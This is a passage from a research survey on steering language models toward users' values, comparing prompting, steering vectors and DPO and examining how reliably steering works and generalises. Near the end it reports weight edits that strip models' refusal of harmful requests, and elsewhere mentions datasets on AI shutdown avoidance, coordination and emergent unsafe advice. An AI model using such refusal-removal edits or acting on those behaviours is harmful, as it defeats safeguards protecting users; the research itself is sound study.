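Poole and Jahanbakhsh want a model's advice to reflect the priorities of the person who asks. They selected 152 value profiles from the questionnaire results of 959 people in the United States, with eight profiles for each of Schwartz's 19 values and as much difference between profiles as possible. Language models then wrote 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict and both sides are defensible. Most of the scenarios were used for the contrast pairs, and 132 were used for the final test.

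For each question, a classifier gives every value $v$ a relevance score $r_v$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. The method multiplies this by $u_v$, the person's score for the value relative to their own average:

$$s_v = u_v\, r_v.$$

The two values with the highest $s_v$ become the targets. In the loan dispute, suppose personal security and care are fully relevant, self-direction is half relevant, and the writer's scores for them are 0.8, −0.4 and 1.2. Multiplying relevance by score gives 0.8, −0.4 and 0.6, so the targets are personal security and self-direction. The prompt names these two as important to the writer and care as a lower priority. Poole and Jahanbakhsh stop at two values because steering with more tended to dilute each one and make the text less coherent.

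They compare this prompt with steering, which adds the two vectors, and with DPO, for which they trained a separate LoRA adapter for each value. A judge model rates how strongly each reply expresses the relevant values. The first number in each cell is the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's own scores. The second is another judge's rating of the reply's logic, from 1 to 5.

| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
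|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 / 4.00 | 0.10 / 4.07 |
| Prompt with all 19 values | 0.29 / 3.64 | 0.40 / 2.90 |
| Prompt with selected values | 0.37 / 3.81 | 0.54 / 3.49 |
| Steering | 0.34 / 3.46 | 0.34 / 3.24 |
| DPO | 0.38 / 3.70 | 0.25 / 3.98 |
| Steering and prompt | 0.48 / 3.16 | 0.54 / 2.74 |
| DPO and prompt | 0.52 / 3.41 | 0.59 / 3.30 |

On Llama, the prompt, steering and DPO have similar effects, and combining the prompt with either steering or DPO has a considerably larger effect. On Qwen, adding steering to the prompt barely changes the match with the person's values and makes the logic much worse. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tuned steering less carefully on Qwen, so better settings might help. DPO with the prompt gives the best match on both models and harms the logic less than steering with the prompt does.

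On both models, the prompt with selected values works better than the one with the whole profile, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh take as evidence that choosing the relevant values matters. Telling the model which lower-priority values to give up also helps, and is easy to do. In a separate comparison on Llama, leaving these values out lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.30, about the level of the whole-profile prompt. This makes sense if values show mainly in trade-offs.

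#### The cost in logic

One published example shows how a reply can lose its logic. Someone asks whether to accept a funded residency to produce a series on street vendors or stay to help neighbours and family. The reply from steering with the prompt warns that accepting the residency might mean missing the chance to create something impactful, then recommends it as a way to create something substantial.

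The loss may be smaller than the judge's scores suggest. When 52 people rated some of the replies by the same criteria, they gave DPO with the prompt 3.88, while the judge gave it 3.41. Unmodified replies scored 4.10 from people and 3.97 from the judge. But the raters agreed very little with each other (kappa = 0.10), and they didn't see any replies from steering, which the judge scored lowest.

#### Which values are hardest to steer

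The match is worst for self-enhancement values. For Llama trained with DPO and given the prompt, the correlation is 0.41 for people whose highest value is power over others and 0.61 for those whose highest value is protecting nature. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that models are harder to steer toward values that conflict with their cautious and prosocial tendencies.

Their figures only partly support this explanation, because the two groups start from different points. Without any intervention, the correlation is −0.04 for people who value power and 0.24 for those who value nature, so it rose by 0.45 and 0.37 respectively. Advice for power-oriented people ends up a worse match mainly because it was a worse match before the intervention. Achievement fits their explanation better, since its correlation rises less, from 0.11 to 0.43, and is still low at the end.

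Readers also notice less of a difference than the correlations suggest. In one study, 51 people rated replies written with the selected-values prompt only 0.19 points higher on the target values than unmodified replies, on a scale from 1 to 6. They didn't rate any steered or DPO-trained replies for values, so it isn't known whether the larger effects in the table would be more obvious to readers.

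### How far a prompt goes on its own

Prompting needs no training data and works on closed models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the selected-values prompt raised the correlation in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's test from 0.06 to 0.35. Even a very simple prompt can have a large effect. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) gave a 13-billion-weight model without safety training 1,000 everyday dialogues to continue. They asked for a short response, with or without the instruction to align it with a named Schwartz value. Adding that instruction raised their overall score from 0.57 to 0.83 out of 1. The score rises when replies contain the value and falls when they lose or lack it.

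The effect differed greatly between values. Self-direction was present in 37% of continuations with the plain prompt and 84% with the value prompt, while conformity rose only from 41% to 51%. The automatic detector behind these figures is often wrong (its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, is 0.66). It also detects only whether a value is present, and a reply can express self-direction but still recommend the conformist option.

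Whether steering beats prompting depends on what is being changed. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that on personality traits, Llama 3.1 8B scored an average of 90.8 with steering and 87.9 with prompting. On imitations of public figures, it scored 51.4 with steering and 89.1 with prompting, probably because a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't add facts about a person. Values are more like tendencies than facts, so steering should work relatively well on them, but in the two value studies that compare it with a careful prompt, steering did better only on Phi. As described earlier, ConVA far outperformed prompting, but the prompt in that comparison didn't ask the model to recommend anything.

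A prompt also stays in the context, where the model can draw on it for every later token, as *One Token Can Be Enough* points out. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, even those unrelated to the value. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that common steering methods don't reproduce a prompt's effect on the activations, and that learning a separate strength for each token improves them. With this change, steering compared well with prompting on personas, but prompting remained better for complex instructions. A request to balance several values is arguably closer to a complex instruction than to a persona.

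### Asking for a value more or less strongly

Steering sets the intensity of a value with a number, while a prompt has to describe it in words. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested how well prompts do this on ten models, using 32 values and 500 questions. The prompt asked the model to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something. A judge model then ranked each reply among reference texts of known intensity, which gave a score from −10 to 10. They chose rankings because direct ratings were unstable. Different models disagreed about whether a text supports or opposes a value in 48% of cases with direct ratings and 29% with rankings.

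Models followed these descriptions to very different degrees. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved a long way in both directions, whereas Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet moved little, especially when asked to reject a value. In one example, Claude refused to play a person who rejects the well-being of those close to them. A developer may welcome that refusal, but it means a prompt can set the value only within limits set by the model's training.

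Prompting also works unevenly across values. Hedonism rose easily but was hard to lower. Security started high, so it had more room to fall than to rise. Conformity barely moved, as in Abbo and Belpaeme's experiment. In a separate test, prompts to reject conformity still produced an average score of 4.7, compared with 7.1 for prompts to value it. When the prompts instead asked the model to reject conformity's two components, obeying rules and avoiding upsetting others, the score fell to −1.7. More specific descriptions may therefore give better control, although the same approach made little difference for benevolence.

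With two similar values, the effects roughly add up, and asking for one more strongly than the other shifts the balance as intended. Opposed values interfere with each other. When Kim and colleagues asked models to reject both conformity and hedonism, one fell sharply while the other changed little or even rose. With five values at different intensities, the value that the prompt described as strongly important largely determined the result. Values the model was told to reject usually moved only towards neutral. When universalism was the strongly important value, conformity could fall even if the prompt asked for it slightly. A prompt can thus put one value first fairly reliably, but it can't reproduce a whole value profile in the right proportions.

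In this study, steering Qwen3 32B with vectors made from descriptions of the Schwartz values shifted some values. The range was limited even at the most effective strengths between −10 and 10, so steering did not offer finer control.

Prompted values also fade in long conversations. Kim and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B to value or reject benevolence strongly, but only in the first of 100 turns. The models' replies drifted back towards neutral, slightly faster when they were told to reject it. Repeating the instruction might prevent this. A steering vector acts on every new token, so there is no obvious reason for its effect to fade in the same way, but Kim and colleagues didn't test steering over a long conversation.

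## How much the effect of a steering vector varies

Most of the steering results described so far are averages. For example, Abootorabi and colleagues found that contrastive activation addition made Qwen3.5 9B choose the answer that expresses the target value 11.7 percentage points more often. That is a net gain of about 47 answers on their 400 test questions. Steering may have moved 47 answers towards the value and none away from it, or 100 towards it and 53 away. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second, steering would often give people the opposite of the intended advice.

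An input is anti-steerable if the steering vector pushes the model the wrong way on it. This is easy to measure when there are only two possible answers. If $y_+$ is the answer that expresses the target value and $y_-$ is the other one, the model's preference is the log-odds

$$m = \log\frac{P(y_+)}{P(y_-)}.$$

The input is anti-steerable if steering lowers $m$. The table shows invented numbers for six yes/no questions about security.

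| Question | Answer that expresses security | $m$ before | $m$ after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | −1.0 | 2.0 | +3.0 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.0 | 2.5 | +2.5 |
| 3 | Yes | −2.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| 4 | No | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | No | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 6 | No | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | | 0.08 | 1.00 | **+0.92** |

The vector raises the average probability of the security answer from 52% to 69%, but lowers it on three of the six questions. Of these three, only question 5 switches to the other answer, so counting changed answers would miss the other two failures.

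A vector unrelated to security would push about half of the inputs each way by chance, so a share of 50% suggests a useless vector more than a harmful one. A fall of 0.01 also counts as much toward the share as a fall of 3, so the share needs to be read together with the size of the changes.

### Differences between inputs, answer formats and prompts

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) published the first systematic study of this variation, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them from a collection that a language model wrote to test chatbots' opinions, personality and attitudes to their own role. For each dataset, they made a vector by contrastive activation addition and tested it at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat. They defined steerability as the slope of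 the best-fit line of log-odds against strength. In the earlier worked example, each unit of strength raised the log-odds by 1, so the steerability was 1. An anti-steerable input has a negative slope.

In every dataset, slopes varied widely between inputs, and some were negative. In the dataset on whether the model would accept a neutral change to its goals, the median slope was high and most inputs were close to it. Datasets with a low median, such as one on preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, more often had two separate clusters of inputs, sometimes with one below zero. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning their slopes were negative. The best layer was nearly always the same for the worst datasets as for the others, so a bad choice of layer doesn't explain why so many inputs were anti-steerable.

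Part of the variation comes from the answer format. In the invented table, all three failures are questions where "No" is the security answer, so that vector seems to push the model towards "Yes" as well as towards security. If "Yes" were the security answer to every test question, the average change would be 2.5 instead of 0.92. Tan and colleagues found similar biases in their vectors, generally towards "Yes", and towards "A" in some datasets and "B" in others. They had randomised which option stood for the behaviour when they made the vectors, so balancing the training examples isn't enough to prevent these biases. A model's ordinary preference for one letter is a different effect, because it affects the log-odds with and without steering and so cancels out of the slope. The vectors' biases explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained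 in others.

They then tested whether vectors made under a standard system prompt still worked when the user's message also encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, for example with the sentence "You believe you are being watched by humans." In other tests, either the system prompt used to make the vector encouraged the behaviour and the user's message in the test discouraged it, or the reverse. Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompt mostly stayed easy to steer (the rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but the effect was weaker on average, and some vectors lost much of their effect.

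Vectors also transferred somewhat less well to prompts that changed the model's unsteered behaviour more. The correlations are weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen), but they suggest a problem, because people usually steer a model towards a value that it doesn't already favour. However, ConVA, which adjusts its steering strength to each activation, kept its success rate under hostile prompts.

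Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across datasets. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. By contrast, fine-tuning on the same survey answers affected different models very differently.

### Similar results from very different vectors

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of this variation in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. (Joschka Braun is not the Braun who studied acquiescence bias.) Braun extended the work in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, put online in February 2026). Both studies use Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 of the datasets from the earlier study. They make each vector from 250 questions and test it at strength 1 on 500 others. About a third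 of all inputs were anti-steerable, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Braun and colleagues compared seven kinds of training prompt and found that none was clearly best. The prompts differed in whether they already contained the answer, whether they included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether they included five examples of it. All seven produced a positive average effect, but between 29% and 43% of inputs were anti-steerable, depending on the kind of prompt. Even in the six most steerable datasets, the share was between 9.5% and 22.5%.

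Vectors for the same behaviour were often quite different when they came from different kinds of prompt, with cosine similarities from 0.07 (almost perpendicular) to 0.86. One reason is that some prompts stop before the answer and others after it, and the model is computing different things at these two points. Still, the vectors tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, often with correlations above 0.8. Agreement on single inputs was much lower and sometimes negative. Two vectors with the same average effect can therefore fail on different questions, and comparing their averages wouldn't show this.

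Braun concludes that steering vectors are unreliable mainly because of how the model represents a behaviour, and that better training data probably can't fix the problem. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because it changed the text around the questions but not the questions themselves. More closely matched examples, like the rewritten pairs in ConVA, might still make a vector more reliable.

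The thesis also estimates how many examples a vector needs. For most datasets, a vector made from 150 examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one made from 500. With 5 to 30 examples, repeated samples gave widely different vectors, which supports the earlier suspicion that the VIAS vectors, made from fewer than 40 pairs each, are noisy. However, a vector can be stable and still have unreliable effects. Some of Braun's vectors, made from 250 examples each, pushed half of the inputs the wrong way.

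### Predicting reliability from the training examples

Two measurements of the training activations help predict which vectors will be reliable. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the difference $\Delta_i$ for each pair of examples and the steering vector $v$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \cos(\Delta_i, v).$$

In the earlier worked example, the differences were (2, −1), (3, 2) and (1, 2), and the steering vector was (2, 1). The differences' similarities to the steering vector are 0.60, 0.99 and 0.80, so the agreement, which is their average, is 0.80. When agreement is low, the differences largely cancel in the average, so the steering vector is much shorter than a typical difference. Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all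 differences in a dataset had the same length, these ratios would mean an agreement of about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable ones.

The other measurement is how well the two classes of examples separate along the steering vector. One takes the dot product of each activation with the vector and computes

$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}_+ - \text{mean}_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{var}_+ + \text{var}_-)}}.$$

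In the worked example, the replies that put security first give 7, 12 and 11, and the others give 4, 4 and 7. The means are 10 and 5 and the variances 7 and 3, so $d'$ is 5/√5 = 2.24. If the classes overlap heavily, an activation's position along the vector is a poor predictor of the model's answer, and moving the activation along the vector is unlikely to change the answer reliably.

Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and better separation both correlated with a larger average effect and fewer anti-steerable inputs. The correlation with average effect arises partly because disagreement shortens the steering vector, and a shorter vector has a weaker effect at the same strength. The share of anti-steerable inputs depends much less on the vector's length, so its correlation with agreement and separation is better evidence.

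However, adding an instruction to the training prompts made the differences agree more without making steering more reliable. This is probably because the instruction adds the same thing to every pair, much like the general tendency to comply that Han and colleagues found in prompted value vectors. These measurements are therefore more useful for comparing behaviours under one kind of prompt than for choosing between kinds of prompt.

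*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) repeated the analysis on six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two classes, which is 5/4 = 1.25 in the worked example. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, which leaves about 42% of the variance unexplained, and directional agreement did nearly as well. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched that direction. This suggests that steering fails when the examples don't reveal the right direction, but the artificial data were built with a single right direction, and real activations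 may not have one. The study also predicts average slopes, not how many inputs go the wrong way.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, instead checks whether the model's output layer can already decode the right answer from an earlier layer's activations. Across 24 simple concepts, such as which continent a place is on, this check's rank correlation with steering success was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. But the correlation was only 0.18 across concepts whose prompts and answers differed in format. The method also needs one-word answers, so it is hard to apply to a value.

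These checks apply to a whole dataset, while *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) predicts success on a single input from the model's activations during the first few tokens of the reply. Its classifier misclassified 20% to 37% of successful cases as having too weak an effect. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts hardly responded at normal strengths. Raising the strength to 8 almost always moved the log-odds, but often made the text incoherent or irrelevant.

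### Other steering methods on up to 36 models

Most of this evidence comes from a few models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested many more, but with three methods that differ from the value vectors described here:

- DoLa compares the model's word predictions at the last layer with those at an earlier layer and favours words whose probability has risen. Its purpose is to make answers more factual.
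- Function vectors add up the average outputs of selected attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between words) while it works through examples of a task. Adding the sum to the activations should make the model do the task without examples.
- Task vectors serve the same purpose, but replace the activation at one layer with the one from a prompt that contains examples.

DoLa originally worked well on the first Llama models. But on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it raised the main accuracy score for only two of ten models, left it unchanged for five and lowered it for three.

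Da Silva and colleagues tested the other two methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. The 11 tasks included giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. The table shows how often steering reached a given share of the accuracy that the same model achieved with five examples in the prompt.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
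| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic because they use the best result for each combination of model and task. The best layer and strength varied widely, and differences in architecture didn't explain why only some models responded.

The percentages can't be applied to value vectors, because a function vector has to make the model produce correct answers, whereas a value vector only has to shift a preference. Function vectors are still the closest comparison, since they are also fixed vectors added at one layer. The more relevant finding is that success on one or two models is weak evidence of success on another. This is consistent with the agreement between models that Tan and colleagues found, because two models can rank behaviours in the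 same order even if one responds far more strongly to steering.

### Which of the datasets concern values

The 36 datasets behind the 3% to 50% figure cover many subjects, and few are about values in the sense used here. They fall roughly into the following groups.

| Subject | Datasets | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Values that match Schwartz's "power" | Seeking power; seeking wealth | 2 |
| Other priorities in choices | Immediate rewards; avoiding shutdown; using force for good ends; manipulating people to reach a goal | 4 |
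| Moral, political and religious positions | Utilitarianism (two versions), deontology, abortion, LGBTQ rights, liberal politics, three religions | 9 |
| Personality and interests | Openness, conscientiousness, narcissism, science, music | 5 |
| Conduct as an AI system | Accepting changed goals (two versions), coordinating with other AIs or copies (three versions), making allies | 6 |
| Beliefs and one decision puzzle | Knowledge of its own nature (five versions), consciousness, being watched, AI risk, the meaning of life, Newcomb's paradox | 10 |

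None of the datasets directly measures care, security, conformity or self-direction. Many of the questions also ask whether the model would make a certain statement, so they resemble survey items more than conflicts between values. The range of 3% to 50% is therefore not an estimate for value vectors.

However, there is little reason to expect value vectors to do better. They are often made with the same method, and a value such as security covers matters as different as debt, bullying and computer passwords. The differences between paired examples are probably less consistent for such a broad value than for a narrow question like whether to accept a neutral change of goals.

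### Checks for anyone steering a value

Several checks follow from these results:

- Measure the change on every test question and report the share that moved the wrong way along with the average. A random vector of the same length gives a baseline.
- Reverse the questions. In the loan dispute, one can ask both "Should I refuse?" and "Should I lend the money?", so that "yes" expresses security in one case and care in the other. If the vector works on only one version, it is probably steering towards a word.
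- Test the vector under system prompts and user instructions that weren't part of its training examples, including some that oppose the value.
- Compute the agreement and separation of the examples before searching for a strength. The split-half test suggested for VIAS is useful here too.
- Repeat the search for a layer and strength, and the tests, on every new model.

Estimates of how many inputs are anti-steerable are also less precise when the test has few questions. If the true share is 30%, an estimate from 20 questions per value, as in Abootorabi and colleagues' comparison, can easily be off by 20 percentage points in either direction. The margin of error is about 9 points with the 100 questions per value that Jin and colleagues used for ConVA, and about 4 points with 500.

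Tests on free-text advice also need several replies to each question, with and without steering. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models sometimes change their verdict when asked the same question again, so a single steered reply that shifts opposite to the intended direction may be due to chance. Comparing the two sets of replies would show whether the vector caused the shift.

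## Whether a changed value shows in new tasks and survives further training

Most of the tests described so far stay close to the data that produced the shift. A developer who strengthens care in a model also needs the model's advice to become more caring, in conversations about debt as well as friendship, and needs the change to last through the next round of training. A model can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. For example, Nie and colleagues' survey training changed ratings reliably, but it changed Reddit verdicts and play in the text adventures much less reliably.

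### From stated values to written advice

Rakshit and colleagues measured how well models' advice matches the values they state, using 4,941 requests for advice that never name a value. For each request, a model first states whether the advice should encourage each of the ten Schwartz values, discourage it or stay neutral. It then writes the advice, once straight away and once after four steps of written reasoning. The judge described earlier labels the advice on the same scale, and any value missing from the advice counts as neutral.

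One measure of the gap is the distance between the two sets of labels,

$$D = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{10} |v_k - a_k|,$$

where $v_k$ is the stated stance on value $k$ and $a_k$ the stance in the advice, each −1, 0 or +1. Suppose a model states that it would encourage both security and benevolence in the loan dispute, and then tells the writer to refuse and forget about the friend. The stance on benevolence has moved from +1 to −1, so the distance is 2/20 = 0.1. GPT-4o's average distance was 0.17 without reasoning and 0.18 with it.

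The other measure, the alignment rate, is an F1 score averaged over the three labels, so a model can't score well by staying neutral on everything. A perfect match scores 1. The table shows the results on the same 500 requests.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice straight away | 0.453 | 0.477 | 0.477 | 0.442 |
| Advice after reasoning | 0.415 | 0.498 | 0.432 | 0.399 |
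| Random labels | 0.303 | 0.307 | 0.284 | 0.302 |

Reasoning made the match slightly worse in three of the four models. GPT-4o often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice, while it was more likely to keep security and universalism. Rakshit and colleagues suspect that training models to give safe and acceptable replies causes this filtering.

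The scores probably exaggerate how often models contradict themselves. If a model says it would encourage five values and its advice promotes only two, the other three count as mismatches, even though short advice can't promote everything. The judge also makes mistakes, so even a perfectly consistent model would score below 1.

Rakshit and colleagues then tried to close the gap with a set of models that compares the values in a text with the stated ones, plans corrections and rewrites the text. Rewriting GPT-4o's finished advice raised the alignment rate from 0.451 to 0.539 after one round and 0.577 after two. Revising the reasoning and then writing new advice from it barely changed the rate, which went from 0.432 to 0.431 after one round and 0.444 after two. Doing both gave rates of 0.533 after one round and 0.521 after two.

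The same judging method guides the rewriting and scores the result, so part of the gain may come from tailoring the advice to that method. Human readers are a better check. Excluding ties, they chose the rewritten advice as the better match for the stated values in 65% to 68% of comparisons, and the advice from revised reasoning in 57% to 60%. With at most 60 comparisons for each version, the figures for revised reasoning could be due to chance. Evaluations should check the advice itself, because a model can reason at length about a newly trained value and then give advice that doesn't reflect it.

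### How the form of the question changes the gap

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in two ways for each of 24 models. The stated ranking comes from asking the model which of two values should generally take priority. The revealed ranking comes from having the model choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas and counting every choice as a win for the values that support the chosen action.

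When models had to pick a side in both the general questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the rankings varied widely across models. In Llama 3.1 405B, it was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal" or "it depends" to the general questions and the ranking excluded those answers. The correlation also rose markedly in other models. But when the dilemmas allowed the same answers, many models rarely chose a side, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

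A forced choice turns a near-tie into a priority, which explains the low correlations in the first version. The higher correlations describe only the priorities on which a model did choose, because models made no choice in 48% to 100% of the general questions.

A change in a survey score can overstate or understate the change in how a model acts. Suppose training lowers the probability that a model ranks security above care from 51% to 49%. A survey that records only the more probable answer will show a reversal, although the model has hardly changed. The same survey would show no change in a model that answers "it depends" both before and after training, even if its probability of advising a user to lend money rises from 30% to 60%.

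Both errors seem to occur in practice. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that giving models a persona clearly changed how they described themselves but hardly changed their sycophancy or risk-taking. Falcon's results for hedonism may show the opposite error, since the verdicts changed but the ratings didn't.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own stated ranking in the system prompt, with instructions to follow it strictly. This helped a few models but often widened the gap, and consistently did so in the Claude models. They cite earlier work in which similar prompts improved alignment by about 23% for a set of three values but only 4% for a set of six. A ranking of 16 values may be too long for a model to apply to every dilemma.

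### From one subject to another

A model that learns a behaviour from medical questions may also show it when asked about home repairs. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a regular pattern in how far such behaviours spread. They define a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short description can capture, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic". They trained five models with 7 to 14 billion weights on answers that show one persona in one subject, such as unsafe medical advice. They then used a judge model to measure how often the replies showed that persona in the training subject and in others.

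If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another subject, the two roughly follow

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = c + s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution used earlier for utilities. It turns a rate of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2. On this scale, called the probit scale, the relation is a straight line with intercept $c$ and slope $s$. The table gives invented examples for two lines with an intercept of −0.5.

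| Rate in the training subject | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.8 | Rate elsewhere, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 62% | 46% |
| 98% | 86% | 62% |

Suppose a model with a slope of 0.8 shows the behaviour in 84% of medical replies and 62% of replies about home repairs. Training it less might lower the home-repair figure to 31%, but the medical figure would then fall to 50%. The model would have moved down the same line, learning the behaviour less well in medical replies and carrying less of it over to home repairs.

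Mukherjee and colleagues found this when they varied the learning rate, training length, amount of data and LoRA rank. The same was true of weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero. In Qwen2.5 14B, changing the weight decay or switching between LoRA and full training altered the slope by at most 0.13. None of these settings is therefore a good way to keep a behaviour inside one subject.

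A single line often fits all five models. For each of 14 pairs of subjects, it explained at least 90% of the variation in the rates on the probit scale. It predicted a model left out of the fit less well, explaining a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy. There were clear exceptions. When the models learned unsafe advice about extreme sports, the slope for medical questions was 0.16 in OLMo 3 7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 in the others. The method also requires measuring a few trained models in both subjects first, so it can't predict the spread to a subject that nobody has tested.

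#### Training only the early or the late layers

Training different layers does change the slope. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time. For unsafe advice, the slope was lower when they trained the last three layers than the first three. This held in all ten pairs of subjects and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. From medical questions to home repairs, for example, the slope was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three.

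The benefit appears only once the model has learned the behaviour well. In the invented table, the shallower line gives less spread when the rate in the training subject is 84% or 98%, but more at 16%. The method made no difference to sycophancy, which spread almost completely whichever layers were trained. Choosing which layers to train won't confine a value that behaves like sycophancy. A developer who wants a value to spread may do better to train the first layers.

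Steering follows a different pattern. In Qwen2.5 14B, it produced the most unsafe advice at middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The best layer for a steering vector therefore isn't a guide to which layers to fine-tune.

#### Why values may not follow the same line

A judge can recognise a persona in a single reply. Unsafe advice is unsafe whatever else the reply contains, so its rate can rise to nearly 100% in every subject. To recognise a value, however, a judge needs to see what the model gives up for it. How often a model favours security depends on whether the alternative is care, pleasure or obedience, and the usual alternatives differ between subjects. The behaviour that expresses a value also varies more, since security may mean saving money in one conversation and changing a password in another. Nobody has yet tested whether the rates at which a model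 favours a value in different subjects lie on a line.

Liu and colleagues tried to predict which other values a model would favour more after training on one value. They compared the values' directions in the model's activations before training. The best method's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the actual changes, while a perfect symmetric measure would have reached about 0.89. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05. These figures concern spread between values rather than between subjects, so they aren't directly comparable with the persona results, but they suggest that much of the spread between values is still hard to predict.

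*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026, a different team) tests more directly whether a changed value carries over to new subject matter. The researchers used opinion-survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers. They trained models on some of the questions, varied the share of examples that gave one group's answer from 0% to 100%, and tested the models on the rest. The models leaned towards the favoured group on the untrained questions too, but less than on the trained ones. Raising the share above about 70% had little further effect. Adding more of the same examples may therefore not help a value carry over to new questions.

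### Steering written into the weights

A steering vector stops working when the operator stops adding it, but some kinds of steering can be made a permanent edit to the weights. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an edit survives ordinary fine-tuning. They presented a shorter version, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, at an ICLR 2026 workshop.

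Take a direction $d$ of length 1 and a matrix $W$ whose output the model adds to its activations. The edit is

$$W' = W - a\,d\,d^{\top}W.$$

With $a = 1$, the matrix's output has no component along $d$. If $d$ pointed along the activation's first coordinate, for example, the edit would set the first row of $W$ to zero. A smaller $a$ weakens the behaviour, and using a plus sign instead of the minus strengthens it. The edit rescales the model's existing output along $d$, so it can't create a new behaviour. Contrastive activation addition, the usual method for values, adds the same vector whatever the activation is, and Glass and colleagues note that this addition can't be folded into these matrices.

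They edited five instruction-tuned models in two ways, to stop them refusing harmful requests and to shorten their replies. They then trained all the weights further, either with SFT on OpenOrca, a general question-and-answer dataset, or with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) using PPO. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then SFT | Edit, then RLHF |
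|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |
| Average | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |

SFT undid most of the edit's effect on behaviour, even though only about 0.1% of the OpenOrca examples are refusals. RLHF hardly changed that effect. Its prompts included harmful requests and its scoring model gave harmful replies lower scores, but this is a weaker signal than example refusals for the model to imitate. SFT and RLHF also used different data and settings, so the comparison doesn't show that RLHF generally undoes less of an edit.

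Further training left the edit almost intact. It restored on average only 0.4% of the original strength along $d$, and less than 2% in every run. It changed the weights more along $d$ than along random directions, but those changes were nearly unrelated to what the edit had removed. The models must have started refusing again through some other mechanism. Glass and colleagues suggest that the models may reuse existing circuits, but didn't trace how this happens. Someone inspecting the weights would find the edit in place and miss that it had largely stopped working.

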